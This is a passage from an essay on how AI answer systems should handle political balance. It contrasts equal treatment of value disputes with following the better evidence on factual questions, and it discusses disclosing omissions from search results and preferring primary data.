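Hagendorff also makes a much broader claim, that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. He supports it partly with research on the personalities of liberals and conservatives and on the records of left- and right-wing governments, and every finding he lists there favors the left. Even if he reports each one accurately, the list has the same weakness as answers A and B. The narrower point about honesty doesn't depend on this broader claim.

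Stray and colleagues reply that most political controversies involve values, on which there is no single correct answer. They suggest including a view when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it seems in the abstract. If an answer has room for *k* views, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have its view represented, so the threshold for four views is a quarter of the population. They also argue that a faction shut out of public debate may turn against democracy, though they would exclude some positions, such as incitement to violence.

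This works well for values but badly for evidence, since a quarter of the population can be wrong about a fact. The best reply to the false-balance objection is therefore to treat values and evidence differently. An answer can give equal space to both sides on whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others. It should follow the better studies on how many jobs disappear, and state how far those studies agree. The two federal principles can also be reconciled this way, by applying truth-seeking to the evidence and neutrality to the values.

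The distinction won't end every argument, because people often disagree about which studies are better, and that disagreement is part of the dispute over the right baseline. A complaint about false balance also doesn't prove that a question is settled. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study objected to a balanced response on school vouchers by writing, "There are not two sides of this coin". Assuming all types of response were shown equally often, only about 15 of some 3,700 ratings of balanced responses came with such a complaint.

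### Omissions and primary data

A system with web search already has the list of results, so it could also disclose what its answer left out, with a sentence such as "The search found ten studies, of which eight reported no job losses, and this answer cites three." A reader could then see whether the three citations were typical. Łajewska and Balog's small experiment gives this idea some support.

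This correction avoids false balance because it reports the actual split in the search results instead of forcing an even one. But it can't reveal documents that the search missed, such as articles from newspapers that block AI crawlers. A count of documents also wouldn't show what an answer leaves out of a document, as when answers A and B each omit half of the government report. To correct that, the system would have to state that the report also contains an estimate for the other side.

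Finally, a system could prefer primary data, such as official employment figures or original studies, over newspapers and think tanks. This would make it harder for a claim to gain authority by passing from one review or news story to the next. It would also give credit to the people who did the research.

Primary data can still mislead. Employment figures show how many jobs a state had before and after a rise, but not how many it would have had without one. Official sources can also serve political interests, as the websites of the Kremlin and the Chinese foreign ministry do. A system choosing from twenty original studies can easily pick three that agree. A careful review of all twenty is a better source for the overall state of the evidence, even though it contains no new data.
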